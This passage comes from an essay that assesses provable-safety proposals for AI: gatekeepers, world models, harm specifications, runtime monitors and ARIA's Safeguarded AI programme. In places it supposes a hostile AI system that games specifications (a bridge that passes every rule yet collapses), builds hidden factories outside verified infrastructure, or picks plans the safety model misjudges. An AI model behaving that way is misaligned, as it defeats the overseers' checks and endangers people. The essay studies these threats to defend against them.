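
They apply this to a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, has a laboratory make the DNA and releases the virus from drones. Under their proposal, the AI system would not produce the design without a proof that the design was safe for humans, the processors would not run an uncertified AI system, and neither the DNA machine nor the drones would start without a proof of safety.

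Tegmark and Omohundro argue that an AI system cannot prove a false theorem, however intelligent it is, and that a hostile AI will very likely find a weakness in any system without a proof of safety. The first claim holds as long as the proof checker is sound, but the second is less certain. A system can be safe even though nobody has found a proof, and defenders can make attacks harder without one. Tegmark and Omohundro are right that only a proof could provide a guarantee, but the guarantee would still depend on the proof's model of the world.

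### Controlling the AI or protecting the infrastructure

Tegmark and Omohundro combine two aims that are easy to confuse. One is to prove how a general AI system will behave, for example that it never lies or invents a biological weapon. The other is to prove that computers, laboratories and power stations can withstand a hostile AI system. Omohundro said in a 2024 online discussion he was concentrating on protecting infrastructure.

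A proof about an AI system's effects has to describe everything the system might affect. A proof about a device can instead treat the AI system as a source of arbitrary inputs, which is how the proofs about the seL4 kernel and the AWS isolation engine treat the programs that the kernel and the engine contain.

| | "The DNA is harmless" | "The machine makes only approved DNA" |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The DNA causes no disease or other harm | Every order carries a valid digital signature from an authority |
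| World model | Human biology and whatever customers might do with the DNA | The machine's circuits, software and sensors |
| What could still go wrong | The biology is mistaken or incomplete | The authority approves something dangerous, or somebody steals its key |

Tegmark and Omohundro's original wording suggests the version on the left. In 2024 Omohundro defended the version on the right, which needs no new biology. Dalrymple and colleagues include both a screening system that limits the risk from any given sequence and a more modest machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. That machine would be useful, but a customer could still order other pathogens.

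Proofs protect only the infrastructure they cover. Another participant in the discussion objected that a hostile AI system could build its own factories in a hidden place. Omohundro agreed that this could be a huge problem. His designs for a safe world require all AI systems to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he expected the period before that to be the most dangerous. He also expected older systems to remain open to attack during the transition.

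### Specifying harm

Suppose we want to prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. Advice to take up running helps most people but could kill someone with an undiagnosed heart condition. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of advice depends on many facts about the world, and that people disagree about borderline cases of harm. They cite proposed formal definitions of harm and causation, but none is generally accepted.

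One difficulty is choosing what to compare an action with. In May 2026 Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan for a British research programme, gave the example of a limit on the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. We could write this as

P(harm if the system acts) − P(harm if it does nothing) ≤ ε

Suppose a patient has a 90 percent chance of dying without an operation and a 20 percent chance with it. A rule that forbids any action with more than a 10 percent risk of death would rule out the operation, while the relative rule, which compares the risk with that of doing nothing, allows it. But suppose the system controls a ventilator, and the patient will certainly die unless it acts. The relative rule then allows a setting with a 99 percent chance of killing the patient, even if a better one is available.

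We could replace harm with something easier to measure, such as the number of injuries a hospital reports. Ordinarily, fewer reports probably mean fewer injuries. But a system that searches for ways to reduce the number might discourage staff from reporting. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss this effect as Goodhart's law and conclude that a specification may have to be very accurate if a powerful planner will optimise against it. Learning the specification from human choices doesn't solve the problem, because even unlimited data often fit several sets of preferences.

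They reply that a whole system can be easier to specify than its parts. For example, we can require a self-driving car to keep a minimum distance from every person and object around it, even though nobody has a formula for which pixels show a pedestrian. They also expect AI systems to help by criticising specifications and finding cases where two candidate specifications disagree, as the agents that audited the CLEVER benchmark did. They point out that most other approaches to AI safety also need some formal statement of what the system should do. These replies work best for systems with a narrow purpose, because a general assistant has no comparably short list of requirements.

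Side effects on other systems are another problem. A participant in the 2024 discussion asked how anyone could prove that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in an old version of the database software MySQL on some internet server. Each message the program sends might be ordinary, and only a particular sequence would cause the failure. To specify "does not break any other system", we would need a description of every other system, including bugs nobody has found.

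Protecting the infrastructure avoids this problem because the proof is about the server instead of the AI system. To prove that a server withstands every possible sequence of messages, we need to describe only that server. But this protects only servers that somebody has verified, and nobody has verified the old database in the example.

### Physics, biology and missing data

In a 2024 critique of both proposals, Andrew Dickson argued that proofs apply to systems of symbols and rules, and that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules that a computer could use to predict the outcomes people care about. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, which let them rule out certain faults in the program, but not a defective transistor or a failed landing. Self-driving cars also use world models, but these are rough approximations,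 and no such car comes with a proof that it won't crash.

Dickson considered biology much harder. To predict precisely how a new virus affects people, he argued, we would have to simulate the virus and a human body over several years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one extremely simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need accurate starting data. By 2024 researchers at Google had mapped about a millionth of a human brain, and the map took 1,400 terabytes of storage. At that rate a whole brain would take 1.4 billion terabytes.

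Defenders of the proposals replied that Dickson had chosen an unnecessarily difficult target, because proving that a machine cannot make the smallpox virus does not require simulating a body. This reply is convincing for known pathogens, but defenders who make it give up the claim that a verifier could recognise every dangerous sequence.

Omohundro answered the objection about physics by arguing that the known laws of particle physics and gravity predict the results of every experiment at energies below about 10^11 electronvolts, whereas a chemical bond involves fewer than 10. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes an earlier objection by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel that a revision of physics could make a safety proof irrelevant. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current theories are accurate within certain limits and that a specification can require the AI system to stay within them.

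Omohundro also pointed out that a proof doesn't need a simulation. A weight on a spring obeys the equation m × a = −k × x, where m is its mass, a its acceleration, k the stiffness of the spring and x the distance from the resting point. If v is its speed, its energy is

E = ½ × m × v² + ½ × k × x²

The energy E changes at the rate m × v × a + k × x × v, which equals v × (m × a + k × x). The equation of motion makes the bracket zero, so E never changes. The part of E that contains v² cannot be negative, so x² is at most 2E/k. If k is 4 and E is 2, the weight never moves more than 1 unit from its resting point. The energy plays the same role here as an invariant in a program.

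Other participants replied that knowing the fundamental laws is not enough. Engineers use different approximations for fluids, friction and semiconductors, which they usually fit to measurements rather than derive from particle physics. Someone who knew only the fundamental laws could not work out in practice how water freezes under high pressure. No one expects a brain or a large neural network to have an invariant as simple as energy, either. Omohundro conceded that the behaviour of intelligent systems is hard to predict in detail but argued that we can prove that they stay within limits.

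The critics have the stronger argument. An AI accident is much more likely to come from a simplified model that leaves out something important than from an undiscovered force of nature, and knowing the fundamental laws isn't enough to determine what a model can safely leave out.

Omohundro's other example was bridges, which engineers build using equations and tables, and which very rarely fall down. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, compared with fewer than 0.4 percent per decade once engineers had better theories. A critic replied that the rules for bridges assume a designer who wants the bridge to stand, and that an AI system with the opposite goal could search for a design that satisfies every rule and still collapses.

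The participants also discussed the ship that lost power in 2024 and destroyed the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore. A circuit diagram does not show that a power supply can fail, and a model of every atom in the ship would be too large to use. No level of detail in between is obviously the right one. Omohundro agreed that proofs cannot prevent physical failures. He wanted proofs to limit the probability of failure and the resulting damage.

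Even with a perfect model, the buyer of a DNA machine would need to know that the machine in front of her is the one the proof covers and not a tampered copy. Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that erases its secret keys when it detects tampering. Ammann's list of the programme's open problems still includes how outsiders can trust that a proof belongs to a particular system.

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both highly accurate and easy to interpret. They suggest that the world model allow a wide range of human behaviour and that the verifier check all of it. This approach is sound, but it can make the system too cautious to be useful. Suppose a car needs two seconds to stop and a pedestrian can run at 8 metres per second. If the model allows pedestrians to do anything physically possible, the car has to slow down for everyone within 16 metres of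 its path. If the model assumes more sensible pedestrians, the car can drive normally, but the proof no longer covers a child chasing a ball.

They also argue that an AI system can be dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. However, a verifier needs a model that is good enough for every plan the system might propose, not just for the one plan an attacker needs. The attacker's model could also be a neural network that no verifier can analyse.

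### When the model is wrong

The strength of a guarantee depends on how likely the world model is to be right. Suppose the proof about the tank gives a risk of 10^-6, and there is a 1 percent chance that the model is wrong in a way that matters, perhaps because a valve can stick. The proof provides no information about that case, so we have to allow for certain failure:

total risk ≤ 0.99 × 10^-6 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.010001

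The guaranteed limit on risk is now about 1 percent, which is 10,000 times weaker than the proof alone suggests. A better proof could reduce the risk under the model to zero, and the total would still be about 1 percent. Lowering it substantially requires improving the model or finding out what happens when the model is wrong. If a wrong model leads to an accident only once in a hundred cases, the total risk is about 10^-4, but evidence for that rate has to come from tests or experience, not from the proof.

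Dalrymple and colleagues recommend including the uncertainty in the world model. If an engineer realizes that the valve could stick, she can add that possibility to the model. The proof then fails, because the pressure could rise by 2 units a minute with no way to lower it, and she learns that the tank needs a second valve. Finding such flaws is one of the main benefits of an explicit model, but it doesn't help with failures that nobody has thought of.

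Errors also accumulate over time. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for a system that provably meets its specification under a model that is wrong with a probability of at most δ at each step. Over n steps, the system should meet the specification in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − δ)^n

The table shows the result for a system that acts once a second, if δ is one in a million.

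| Running time | Steps | Guaranteed probability of meeting the specification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3,600 | 99.6% |
| 1 day | 86,400 | 91.7% |
| 1 week | 604,800 | 54.6% |
| 30 days | 2,592,000 | 7.5% |
| 1 year | 31,536,000 | practically 0 |

To guarantee 99 percent for a year, δ would have to be about 3 in 10 billion. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest approving a system for a limited time and verifying it again before it continues. They also want a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and hands control to a simpler backup if the two differ. The tank's monitor could open a mechanical relief valve. A self-driving car needs a more elaborate backup, because switching off its controller on a motorway would be dangerous.

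A model's errors can affect a capable planner's choices more often than the average error rate suggests. Suppose a model mistakes a dangerous plan for a safe one in 1 of every 10,000 cases. A planner that compares a million plans will encounter about 100 such mistakes, and it may select one of these plans because plans that don't avoid a real danger often take less time or fewer resources. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey that draws on 163 works, concludes that accurate predictions are not enough to show that a system is safe. Errors in what the system observes, remembers or carries out can also lead to unsafe decisions.

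Some researchers hope to measure the error in an agent's world model. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn world models that a verifier can analyse, and that the agents correct these models as they gain experience. It cites earlier work in which agents learned such models with a measurable error. The measurement is useful only if it covers the situations the agent will enter later, and a capable agent is likely to enter new ones.

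### Is formal verification overrated?

In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) questioned how much any of this would contribute to AI safety. He maintains Hypothesis, a testing tool that about a million programmers use. He likes formal methods but thinks many papers claim too much for them.

He argued that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools, and that proofs that treat its rounded numbers as exact are irrelevant to the real model. The results of the 2026 verification competition support his claim about size. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current methods cannot provide strong assurances about the behaviour of the most advanced systems. But this objection does not apply to a verifier that checks each proposed action and ignores the weights, like the one for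 the tank.

He objects that world models only move the problem, because somebody still has to convince him that the model matches reality. He would rather ask directly what could go wrong and why. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so a regulator can challenge them. They are right about the tank, where the verifier covers an enormous number of combinations of events that no engineer could examine one by one. The objection holds for a chatbot, where most of the uncertainty is in the list of possible harms, and a proof adds little until somebody has written that list.

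One alternative to deploying general AI systems is to use AI to write verified software. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the powerful systems people deploy will generally not be neural networks, because networks are too messy to verify. Hatfield-Dodds supports verified software but doubts that explicit programs can compete with machine learning at what machine learning does best. He also thinks restricting AI to a passive tool is unstable, because somebody could turn the tool into an agent with a single loop of code that queries it for the best next action, carries out that action and repeats.

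Dalrymple and colleagues expect verification to become easier, since developers could reuse specifications and methods for each new system. AI systems that write proofs have already reduced some of the work. But making proofs easier to produce doesn't address Hatfield-Dodds's point about performance, because nobody has an explicit program that recognises pedestrians as well as a trained network does.

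### Machines and power grids

World models are most reliable for machines, partly because engineers can change the machine to fit the model. A factory that puts a fence around a robot no longer has to predict how people near its arm will behave. Dalrymple and colleagues note that engineers already write world models by hand for aircraft controllers and routinely specify that a robot should avoid collisions or a drone should stay within a safe region.

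Power grids are a harder case. The physics of generators and cables is well known, but demand, weather and equipment failures are uncertain, and a grid is very large. Ammann thinks it may be infeasible to prove directly that a neural network keeps a grid stable, and she considers neural certificates a promising alternative.

A certificate of this kind is a function V that gives every state of the system a number, which is never negative. For a system with random disturbances, suppose that whatever the current state is, the expected value of V after the next step is no higher than its present value. Mathematicians call such a process a supermartingale, and a theorem about it gives

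P(V ever reaches L) ≤ (starting value of V) / L

If V starts at 1 and is at least 1,000,000 in every unsafe state, the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 10^-6. This is the kind of guarantee Dalrymple and colleagues want, and unlike the calculation for the tank, it has no time limit.

Finding V by hand is impractical for a complicated system, so researchers train a neural network to compute it. As with certified training, a separate verifier then checks that the condition on V holds in every state, for example by branch and bound. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists a project at the University of Birmingham on certificates based on supermartingales.

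System size is still a problem. The simple controllers in the 2026 verification competition had states of two to six numbers, while a national grid has thousands of interacting parts. Verifiers could work on the parts separately if engineers could prove how the parts affect one another. Until then, a good world model of a power grid does not mean anyone can prove much about a neural network that controls it.

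### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas was to be Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body. Dalrymple directed it at first. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work while a verified "gatekeeper" checked its outputs. This was meant to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind such gatekeepers. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams received funding to develop quantitative guarantees for safety-critical uses.

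The programme changed direction in November 2025, when ARIA announced in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that it had stopped selecting a team to develop specialised machine learning for the gatekeeper. Dalrymple explained that every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so many of the necessary abilities would probably arrive without ARIA's help. ARIA moved the £18 million it had set aside for the machine learning work to tools for mathematical modelling and proof.

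ARIA also turned to cybersecurity and dropped the planned second phase of applications to physical systems, although the existing projects could continue. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* attributes the change to AI advancing faster than expected, which disproved the assumption that developers might not make dangerous AI systems openly available. A gatekeeper offers little protection if anyone can run a similar system without one. Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as director, added in May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

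In effect, ARIA moved from controlling what AI systems do to protecting infrastructure from them. It cited the speed of AI progress and the lack of political agreement, not a failed experiment. The change is therefore not evidence that gatekeepers cannot work, but it leaves the original idea largely untested.

ARIA has a good argument for starting with cybersecurity. An attack made only by sending data to a computer has to go through its code and hardware, so ARIA considers the possible routes of attack bounded and believes that defenders can gain the advantage. Ammann also cites an American military research programme in which verified components, among them seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. However, Spectre also needed only code running on a processor, and it succeeded because the proofs had left out timing. The routes of attack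 may be bounded, but they outnumber those in most existing models.

ARIA has since chosen eight cybersecurity projects, with total funding of £22 million. Their aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* describes a further funding call, with £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team. Applications are open on a rolling basis, and the next cut-off is 31 October 2026. Each team must state its assumptions about the attacker, and ARIA pays a separate group to attack the finished component.

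The results so far are mostly groundwork. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. ARIA has not reported a measured reduction in risk from any deployed gatekeeper. The programme ends in late 2027, and Ammann has left open whether progress will justify another round of funding for applications before then.
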